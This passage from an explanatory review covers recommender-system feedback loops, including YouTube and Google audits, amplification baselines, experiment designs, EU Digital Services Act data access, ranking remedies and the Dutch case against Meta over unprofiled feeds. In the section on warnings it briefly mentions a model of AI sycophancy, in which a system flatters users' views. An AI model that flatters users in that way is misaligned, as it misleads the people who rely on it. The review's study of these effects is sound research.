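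The accounts then separated. One watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed the recommendations. One always took the "up next" video, one chose at random from the sidebar, and one chose at random from the homepage. If the recommender pulls people towards extremes, the accounts that follow it should watch more partisan videos than the person did.

On average, YouTube's recommendations led to less partisan videos than users chose for themselves. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist videos and grew with the number of far-right videos among the first 60 they watched. Twenty more far-right videos among those 60 were associated with a gap 0.04 to 0.06 larger on the researchers' partisanship scale, or half to three quarters of a standard deviation.

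The method also helped explain why people who watch several highly partisan videos in a row tend to watch more of them later. Browsing records alone could not show whether their interests had changed or the recommender had overreacted. Accounts that had watched the same run of videos and then followed recommendations moved to milder content than the real people did, which suggests that the people's interests had changed.

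In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist watches. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. The experiment measures how long a viewing history continues to influence recommendations, regardless of whether the viewer's taste changes.

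Hosseinmardi and colleagues use "preference" for the gap between a person's viewing and the recommendations. That goes a little too far, because YouTube's recommender was running while the person built up their viewing history. Some of the 60 later videos may have been recommendations the person accepted, and years of earlier recommendations may have influenced what they liked. The experiment shows that YouTube would not have pushed these people further from that point on, but it does not show how they reached that point.

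The researchers also replayed several months of viewing in two or three days and had no data from phones. Their results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm and said the change had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Nobody can now recreate the old algorithm to test whether it radicalized people.

### Exposure and engagement in search

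Search engines allow a simpler comparison, between the links a person sees and the links she follows. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) compared the two for American users in 2018 and 2020. Differences in how much partisan news Google showed people were small and inconsistent, and partly due to what they searched for and to demographics such as age. Differences in what people chose to read were clearer. In both years, compared with independents, strong Democrats read more left-leaning news and strong Republicans read more right-leaning news.

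Differences in exposure can also mislead, as the 2018 data show. Strong Republicans saw more unreliable news in their results than independents did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for demographics and the wording of searches. This suggests that Google wasn't treating people differently because they were Republicans. However, if someone searches for a phrase because an algorithm showed her a story last week, adjusting for her search terms also removes part of the feedback loop from the estimate.

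Clicks reflect a link's position as well as people's preferences. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that a link's rank influenced people's choice of news more than their familiarity with the source did. Researchers can measure the effect of position by shuffling the results at random, as D'Ignazi and colleagues did with news stories, and subtract that effect before treating the remaining clicks as evidence of preference.

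### How two baselines give opposite verdicts

The simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also shows how much measured bias depends on the baseline. Far-right items make up 75 of the 600 items, or 12.5%. The simulation suggests that users with a strong taste for these items choose them about 17% of the time. Its formula for taste implies that the same users would choose them about 40% of the time if they could pick freely from all 600.

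| Baseline | Far-right share at baseline | Share with the recommender | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available items | 12.5% | 17% | Amplified |
| The users' own tastes | About 40% | 17% | Reduced |

Neither verdict is wrong, because they use different baselines. Comparing with all available items shows whether these users get more far-right content than random selection would give them, while comparing with their tastes shows whether they get more than they want. A regulator worried about illegal content would probably care how much people see, whether or not they want it. Taste matters more to someone who fears that platforms manipulate their users, but it is harder to observe because no one can look through everything on a platform.

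*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) used a third baseline, each user's own history, to measure the amplification of items with content warnings, such as for gore. In one of its datasets, random recommendations amplified such items the most, and a personalized recommender reduced them. Because random selection treats all items alike, it gives people who avoid gore as much of it as everyone else. Jonathan Stray and colleagues concluded in a 2024 review that amplification is not a well-defined measure for most recommender systems. Researchers can still use it to answer a specific question if they state the baseline.

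### Other sources of error

Users influence one another, which can hide much of an algorithm's effect in an experiment. Suppose a new ranking directly removes 10 hostile posts from every 100 that a user sees. Users with the new ranking also repost fewer hostile posts, which would remove another 8 from everyone's feed if the whole platform used the new ranking. If a random half of users get it, their feeds lose 10 + 4 = 14 hostile posts, and the other half's feeds lose 4. The measured difference is 10, although the full effect is 18. Researchers can avoid most of this error by giving the new ranking to whole communities that have little contact with each other.

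The effects of earlier exposure can also persist. For example, people who switched off X's algorithm still followed accounts it had led them to. Researchers can therefore measure an algorithm's full effect better by studying new users or, if they use bots, by giving them new or fully reset accounts.

Platforms can change their algorithms during a study without telling anyone, as Meta did around the 2020 election. A control group that runs at the same time keeps researchers from mistaking such a change for an effect of the experiment, but the results then reflect a mixture of algorithms. Running a few scripted accounts throughout the study would help researchers notice when the recommendations change.

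Finally, most studies rely on software to label posts, and labeling errors can shrink or distort the measured difference between feeds. Suppose 20% of posts in a chronological feed and 30% in a ranked feed are angry, and a classifier correctly labels 80% of angry posts but also labels 10% of calm ones as angry. The measured shares will be 24% and 31%, so a difference of 10 points becomes 7. If the classifier labels sarcastic posts as angry and the ranked feed contains more sarcasm, the measured shares could differ even when the feeds contain equal shares of angry posts.

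Labelling sources instead of posts causes a similar problem. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave every video from a YouTube channel the same partisanship score. If the recommender picked the most extreme videos from each channel, their measure would not detect it. About 20% of the videos had no score at all, though the researchers repeated the analysis with estimated scores as a check. In any such study, people should label a random sample of posts from each feed to show whether the labelling software makes different mistakes in each.

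### A minimal test for a closed loop

A loop is closed only if people's responses change the model and the changed model then changes people. To detect this, an experiment needs at least three groups:

- **Closed loop:** people see the output of a model that the researchers retrain each round on those people's own answers.
- **Open loop:** people see the output of a model that the researchers retrain just as often, but on answers from people who have never seen a model's output.
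- **No model:** people do the same task alone, and their answers train the model for the open-loop group.

The open-loop and no-model groups differ only in whether people see a model, so comparing them shows how much a model affects people without any feedback. Comparing the closed-loop and open-loop groups shows what the feedback adds. If the closed-loop group is no more biased than the open-loop group, the model may still be harmful, but the experiment has not detected a feedback loop.

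The procedure could be as follows:

1. Before the experiment, define the bias, the baseline and the scale.
2. Test everyone without a model, then assign them to groups at random.
3. In each round, let people work with their model, or alone in the no-model group. Then test them on new items without help, and test each model on a fixed set of items that is not used in training.
4. Retrain the models on equal numbers of answers and repeat for at least five rounds.
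5. Take the models away and test people again after a few weeks.

Researchers need to run several separate copies of each feedback loop, because everyone in a loop shares a model and one odd training run could affect them all. Simulating users first can help researchers decide how many copies to run, though it can't predict how real people will respond.

Measuring emergent bias takes several rounds because a single round can't show whether the bias is levelling off or speeding up. In the linear model, next bias = h + g × current bias, each increase is g times the previous one, where g is the loop gain. If the bias is 3.00, 5.25 and then 6.94 points, it rises by 2.25 and then 1.69, so the gain is about 0.75. Biases of 3.00, 6.75 and 11.44 points give a gain of about 1.25. But if each measurement has a standard error of half a point, three rounds are not enough to distinguish a gain of 0.75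 from one above 1.

Researchers also need to follow the same groups over time, because comparing them only at the end can hide a trend they all share, as in the simulations of shopping and music listening by Barlacchi and colleagues.

### Access to platform data in the EU

Outside researchers can run such a test on their own software, but not on a large platform, because they can't retrain its models and rarely know what it showed each user. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives them a legal way to get some of this information. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the services covered have included ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox since August 2026. The EU classes ChatGPT as a search engine because the law has no category for chatbots.

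Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, describes two ways researchers can get data from platforms. Under Article 40(12), they ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data. For any other data, they apply under Article 40(4) to a national regulator, which can grant them "vetted researcher" status and request the data on their behalf. Applicants for this status must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. The data must also be necessary for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health, and the results must be free to read.

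Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data under the EU's Digital Services Act since late October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Regulators had approved no applications by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a summary of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

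Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the rejections in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team applied on the day the portal opened, to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for data on reshares outside the platform, reported content and internal moderation guidelines, among other things. In February 2026 the Irish regulator, which handles TikTok, found that the application failed five of the seven criteria. It also found that the researchers hadn't proved they were academics, because their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages.

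Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They treated the application like a grant proposal, but it was a legal procedure under Irish law that needed their universities' lawyers and security officers. They also doubt that the route will solve the general shortage of platform data, because the burden of proof is high and some of the data may be too sensitive for other researchers to use in checking the published findings. Strict vetting is reasonable for records of what millions of people read, but it makes quick replication unlikely.

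The most valuable data for research on feedback loops may be the results of platforms' own A/B tests, which show different versions of a feature to randomly chosen users. Researchers could use these results to measure the effect of a ranking change without running a new experiment, though most of the tests would share the problem of users influencing one another. Bruns recounts that researchers asked for access to these tests while the EU was working out the rules. Applicants still have to guess what data a platform holds, because the catalogues that platforms must publish remain superficial.

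## What weakens the loop?

A remedy can weaken the loop by changing what the system records, how it weighs those records, what it shows people, or how people respond. In the linear model, lowering the loop gain by 10% nearly halves the final bias if the gain is 0.9, but reduces it by only about 9% if the gain is 0.5. In both cases, the bias that people bring themselves remains.

### Correcting the click log

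A click log contains responses only to items the system showed. Causal correction estimates how people would have responded if the system had shown everything to everyone. The usual method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each click by the probability that the system would show that item to that user.

Suppose a music service shows song A to 900 of 1,000 similar listeners and song B to the other 100. Ninety people click on A and 15 click on B, so A looks six times as popular. Dividing each song's clicks by its probability of being shown (0.9 for A and 0.1 for B) gives 100 for A and 150 for B, the numbers expected if all 1,000 listeners had seen both songs. A model trained on the corrected numbers will favour B, so A's greater exposure no longer reinforces itself.

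In 2017, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues tested a correction of this kind on a live search engine for scientific papers. Users clicked more often on the corrected model's results than on those of a model trained on raw clicks. This is good evidence that the correction improves a ranking, but the researchers did not study a feedback loop over many rounds of retraining.

The method makes estimates less precise. If the service had shown B to only one listener in 1,000, a single click would count as 1,000. Engineers often cap such weights, which brings back some of the bias. The correction also can't provide information about songs the service never shows, or undo a change in taste. If years of recommendations have led people to love song A, the corrected data will accurately reflect that preference.

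Random exploration fills some of the gaps in the log by giving a few places in the feed to items picked by chance. If the system's best guess gets a click 10% of the time and a random item 4% of the time, giving a tenth of the places to random items reduces total clicks by 6%. The evidence that this protects users is mostly theoretical and rather mixed. In De Pasquale and colleagues' model, random items made the two camps slightly less extreme, but in Jiang and colleagues' simulations, they did not stop users' interests from drifting. Exploration is therefore better at filling gaps in the system's data about users than at countering changes in the users themselves.

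### Ranking by users' stated values

A platform can also change how much each signal counts. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, asking people which tweets they wanted to see produced a less angry feed, but this method would require people to rate many posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a method that asks people about their general values instead, so software can apply the answers to any post.

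The language model GPT-4o scores each post on each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 (doesn't support the value) to 6 (strongly expresses it). On 4,562 posts that people had labelled, its scores were on average slightly closer to the human consensus than a single person's were. The user sets a slider for each value between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). A post's rank depends on the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the slider setting for that value.

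For example, a user might set caring to 1 and power to −0.5 and leave everything else at 0. A post about a neighbour who cooks for the sick, with 5 for caring and 0 for power, gets 5 points. A post about a tough mayor who opened a shelter, with 4 for each, gets 4 − 2 = 2. A boast about crushing a rival, with 0 for caring and 6 for power, gets −3.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise the result in their own X feeds. In the first experiment, 141 people saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They correctly identified the feed ranked by that value in 76% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more than one.

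Among the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, the new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. X's order gave the most prominence to pleasure and novelty. The new feeds contained more posts about other people's welfare, equality and nature, though the average increase for these values was only about a tenth of the maximum possible. The researchers conclude that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because a random shuffle would also be unrelated to X's order. Participants' choice of sliders is better evidence, because it broadly matched their questionnaire answers. But each experiment lasted a single session, so neither tested whether people would enjoy such a feed or keep using it.

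People could use the sliders to build themselves an echo chamber. The stated-preference feed in the Twitter audit contained fewer posts from the other political side. The researchers acknowledge the risk and suggest limiting how far a user can move a value from the population's typical level, so that nobody can mute an opposing value completely. They also suggest adding broadly appealing posts that express opposing values, but they tested neither idea.

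One clear advantage of the sliders over engagement is that they stay where the user put them, so an angry reply doesn't raise the weight on anger. However, the method only rearranged posts that X had already selected. The researchers ask whether X's algorithm would learn from people's engagement with the rearranged feed. If it did, the feedback loop would continue through the selection of posts.

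### Passing on a more representative set of opinions

Social media also show people what others think, which can amplify a bias that the group shares. Hiding other people's opinions would prevent this but would also remove useful information. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues tested a way to keep the information while removing most of the amplification.

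Participants saw 100 blue and green dots for a second, judged which colour was more common, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Some were also paid for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. This gave them no reason to change their answer, but it biased them towards seeing more of that colour. Participants took part in successive groups of eight, and those in a social network saw how the previous group had judged the same dots.

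The first experiment, with 2,400 people, showed that working in a network increased bias. People paid for a colour chose it 56.2% of the time when they worked alone and 61.8% in a network. The network also raised their accuracy, from 60.8% to 64.6%. According to Hardy and colleagues, people treat others' answers as evidence without allowing for the bias behind them, so each group passes on its own bias along with the bias it inherited.

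Their remedy, resampling, gives each answer a weight before passing it on:

weight = probability of this answer in the whole population / probability of this answer from this person

Suppose the dots are evenly split between green and blue. Someone who is paid for green says "green" 75% of the time, while the whole population, half of it paid for each colour, says "green" 50% of the time. Each green answer from a person paid for green therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, and each blue answer gets 0.5/0.25 = 2. If six people in a group of eight such people say "green", the green answers and the blue answers each have a total weight of 4. The software draws eight answers at random according to these weights, so the next group sees about four green answers instead of six. If most of the dots really are green, the whole population will tend to say "green" too, so the method keeps most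 of the green answers without needing the right answer.

Two further experiments tested resampling. In one, with 2,464 people, participants chose their paid colour 54.0% of the time alone, 56.7% in an ordinary network and 54.5% in a network with resampling. In the other, with 960 people, the network passed on the answers of more biased people more often, as social media may do. The corresponding figures were 52.7%, 57.6% and 54.0%. Resampling removed about four fifths of the amplification in the first experiment and three quarters in the second, without a significant loss of accuracy in either.

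Resampling worked partly because the biases in the whole population cancelled out. If nearly everyone had been paid for green, a representative sample would have been biased towards green too. The software also has to estimate each person's bias, which was easy when everyone judged the same 16 displays. Hardy and colleagues suggest that a real platform could use the political leaning of the links people share. They warn that people may be harder to influence on subjects tied to their identity. A task about dots also can't show whether resampling would make a feed less engaging.

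### Bridging and added diversity

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like one post, while 45% of each group like another. Ranking by the average of the two figures puts the first post higher, 50% to 45%. A simple bridging rule that ranks by the lower figure puts the second post higher, 45% to 10%. Under this rule, authors can no longer get ahead by pleasing one side and angering the other. X's Community Notes similarly publishes a note on a misleading post only if people who tend to disagree with each other find the note helpful.

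The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the best field test of bridging so far. In it, Stray and colleagues tested five rankings, which used bridging, added unfamiliar material, or did both.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No significant change |
| Bridging, less toxicity | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | 0.042 SD lower |
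| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | No significant change |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, liberals took a typically conservative view | No significant change |
| Added news | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources, up to 15% of the feed | 0.044 SD lower |

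The two rankings that worked best reduced hostility or added reliable news. Diverse approval, the ranking closest to the basic idea of bridging, had no significant effect on polarization. The differences between the rankings may be due to chance, but the trial gives little reason to think that cross-party appeal is enough by itself. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, which moved hostile posts down people's feeds, also suggests that reducing hostility matters.

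On average, the new rankings reduced active time by only about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and increased it by 19 on X. Diverse approval was the only new ranking that reduced time on X. X's existing ranking apparently does not maximise the time people spend there, because if it did, a new ranking could not have increased it.

Users in the trial reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 SD on average and by more than 0.06 SD when their feeds added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and contradicted expectations are unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. They also found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, although people's general trust in others rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

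The reduction in polarization only just reached statistical significance, and the study had ten main outcomes, so chance is a real possibility, but the estimates for all five rankings pointed the same way. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, which is plausible, though only a platform could test it. They note that the extension didn't work on phones and that people writing posts had no reason to write differently for a few thousand participants.

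### Warnings

Warnings are meant to change how people respond to an algorithm without changing the algorithm itself. They are easy to add, but they require people to notice a bias that is often hard to see. Warnings did not fully protect users in the model of sycophancy, and the experiments with tissue samples left it unclear whether warnings reduce the bias people keep after they stop using an AI.

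Making the system more accurate requires less of its users, and people who worked with Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves. This remedy is possible only where there is a right answer, so it can't be applied to much of what appears in a social media feed.

### The legal right to a feed without profiling

In the EU, users of very large platforms have a legal right to opt out of part of the loop. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires these platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling (personalising content using data about the user's behaviour). Article 27 requires them to let users choose between feeds directly and easily, and Article 25 prohibits manipulative design. A feed without profiling could be chronological, but it could also show everybody the most popular posts, and popularity can create a loop of its own.

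The first major test of these rules was a private lawsuit that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta in September 2025. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the group complained that Facebook and Instagram hid the alternative feed and switched users back to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections. On 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the alternative feed easy for Dutch users to find and to remember their choice. The court reasoned that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue".

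The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order on 10 March 2026 (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*). It kept the penalty for non-compliance at €100,000 a day but doubled the maximum to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

The appeal was mainly about urgency and penalties, because Meta had withdrawn its objections on whether it broke the law in order to raise them in full proceedings. The judgment refers to "(alleged) ongoing unlawful conduct". EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), a joint statement by Bits of Freedom and other campaigners, therefore overstates the ruling when it presents it as confirmation that Meta broke the law. A spokesperson told Reuters that Meta was confident it complied with the DSA.

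Meta changed its apps on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. According to EDRi, Meta made the changes only for users in the Netherlands. After months of testing, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported in August that Meta now seemed to be following all the court's orders. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

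A regulator could extend them to the rest of the EU. Coimisiún na Meán's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) announced on 5 May that the Irish regulator would examine whether both platforms make the alternative feed hard to reach or manipulate people out of choosing it. The regulator can fine Meta up to 6% of turnover. Brandstätter's *Meta under two Irish DSA probes over recommenders, interface design* (2026) reported that Meta rejected the suggestion that it had broken the rules.

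### Why an off switch may do little

Even an off switch that works perfectly may do little to reverse the loop's past effects, because users still follow the accounts the algorithm led them to. This may be why switching off X's algorithm had no detectable effect on long-standing users' opinions in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

The switch also leaves everyone else's feed as it was. If 5% of users turn profiling off, the model still learns from the other 95%, and authors still write for them. It is unknown how many people would use the switch. Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the European Commission was still seeking outside experts to find out, among other things, how often people switch to feeds without profiling.

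A platform could make the switch more effective by offering it to new users when they join. For existing users, it could list the accounts they first found through a recommendation and let them unfollow those accounts in one step. There is some evidence that changing whom people follow can help. Stray and colleagues describe an experiment by Ro'ee Levy in which subscribing to news outlets from the other political side reduced the gap in people's feelings towards the two parties by about one point out of 100.

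The right to switch to an unprofiled feed may be worth having even if it doesn't change anyone's opinions. The Dutch court based its order on users' autonomy and their freedom to gather information, and didn't require proof that such a feed would make them less polarized.

Regulators have to change the default feed to protect people who never open their settings. The European Commission has begun to try this under other parts of the Digital Services Act, which require large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission’s crosshairs over addictive design* (2026) describes preliminary findings against TikTok in February and Meta in July. The features at issue in Meta's case included highly personalised recommendations, infinite scroll and autoplay.

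On 6 November 2026, the European Commission objected directly to a feedback loop. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* states that the more users interact with a type of content, the more content like it TikTok recommends, and that this can harm them when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The finding is preliminary and covers both how TikTok assessed this risk and what it did to reduce it.
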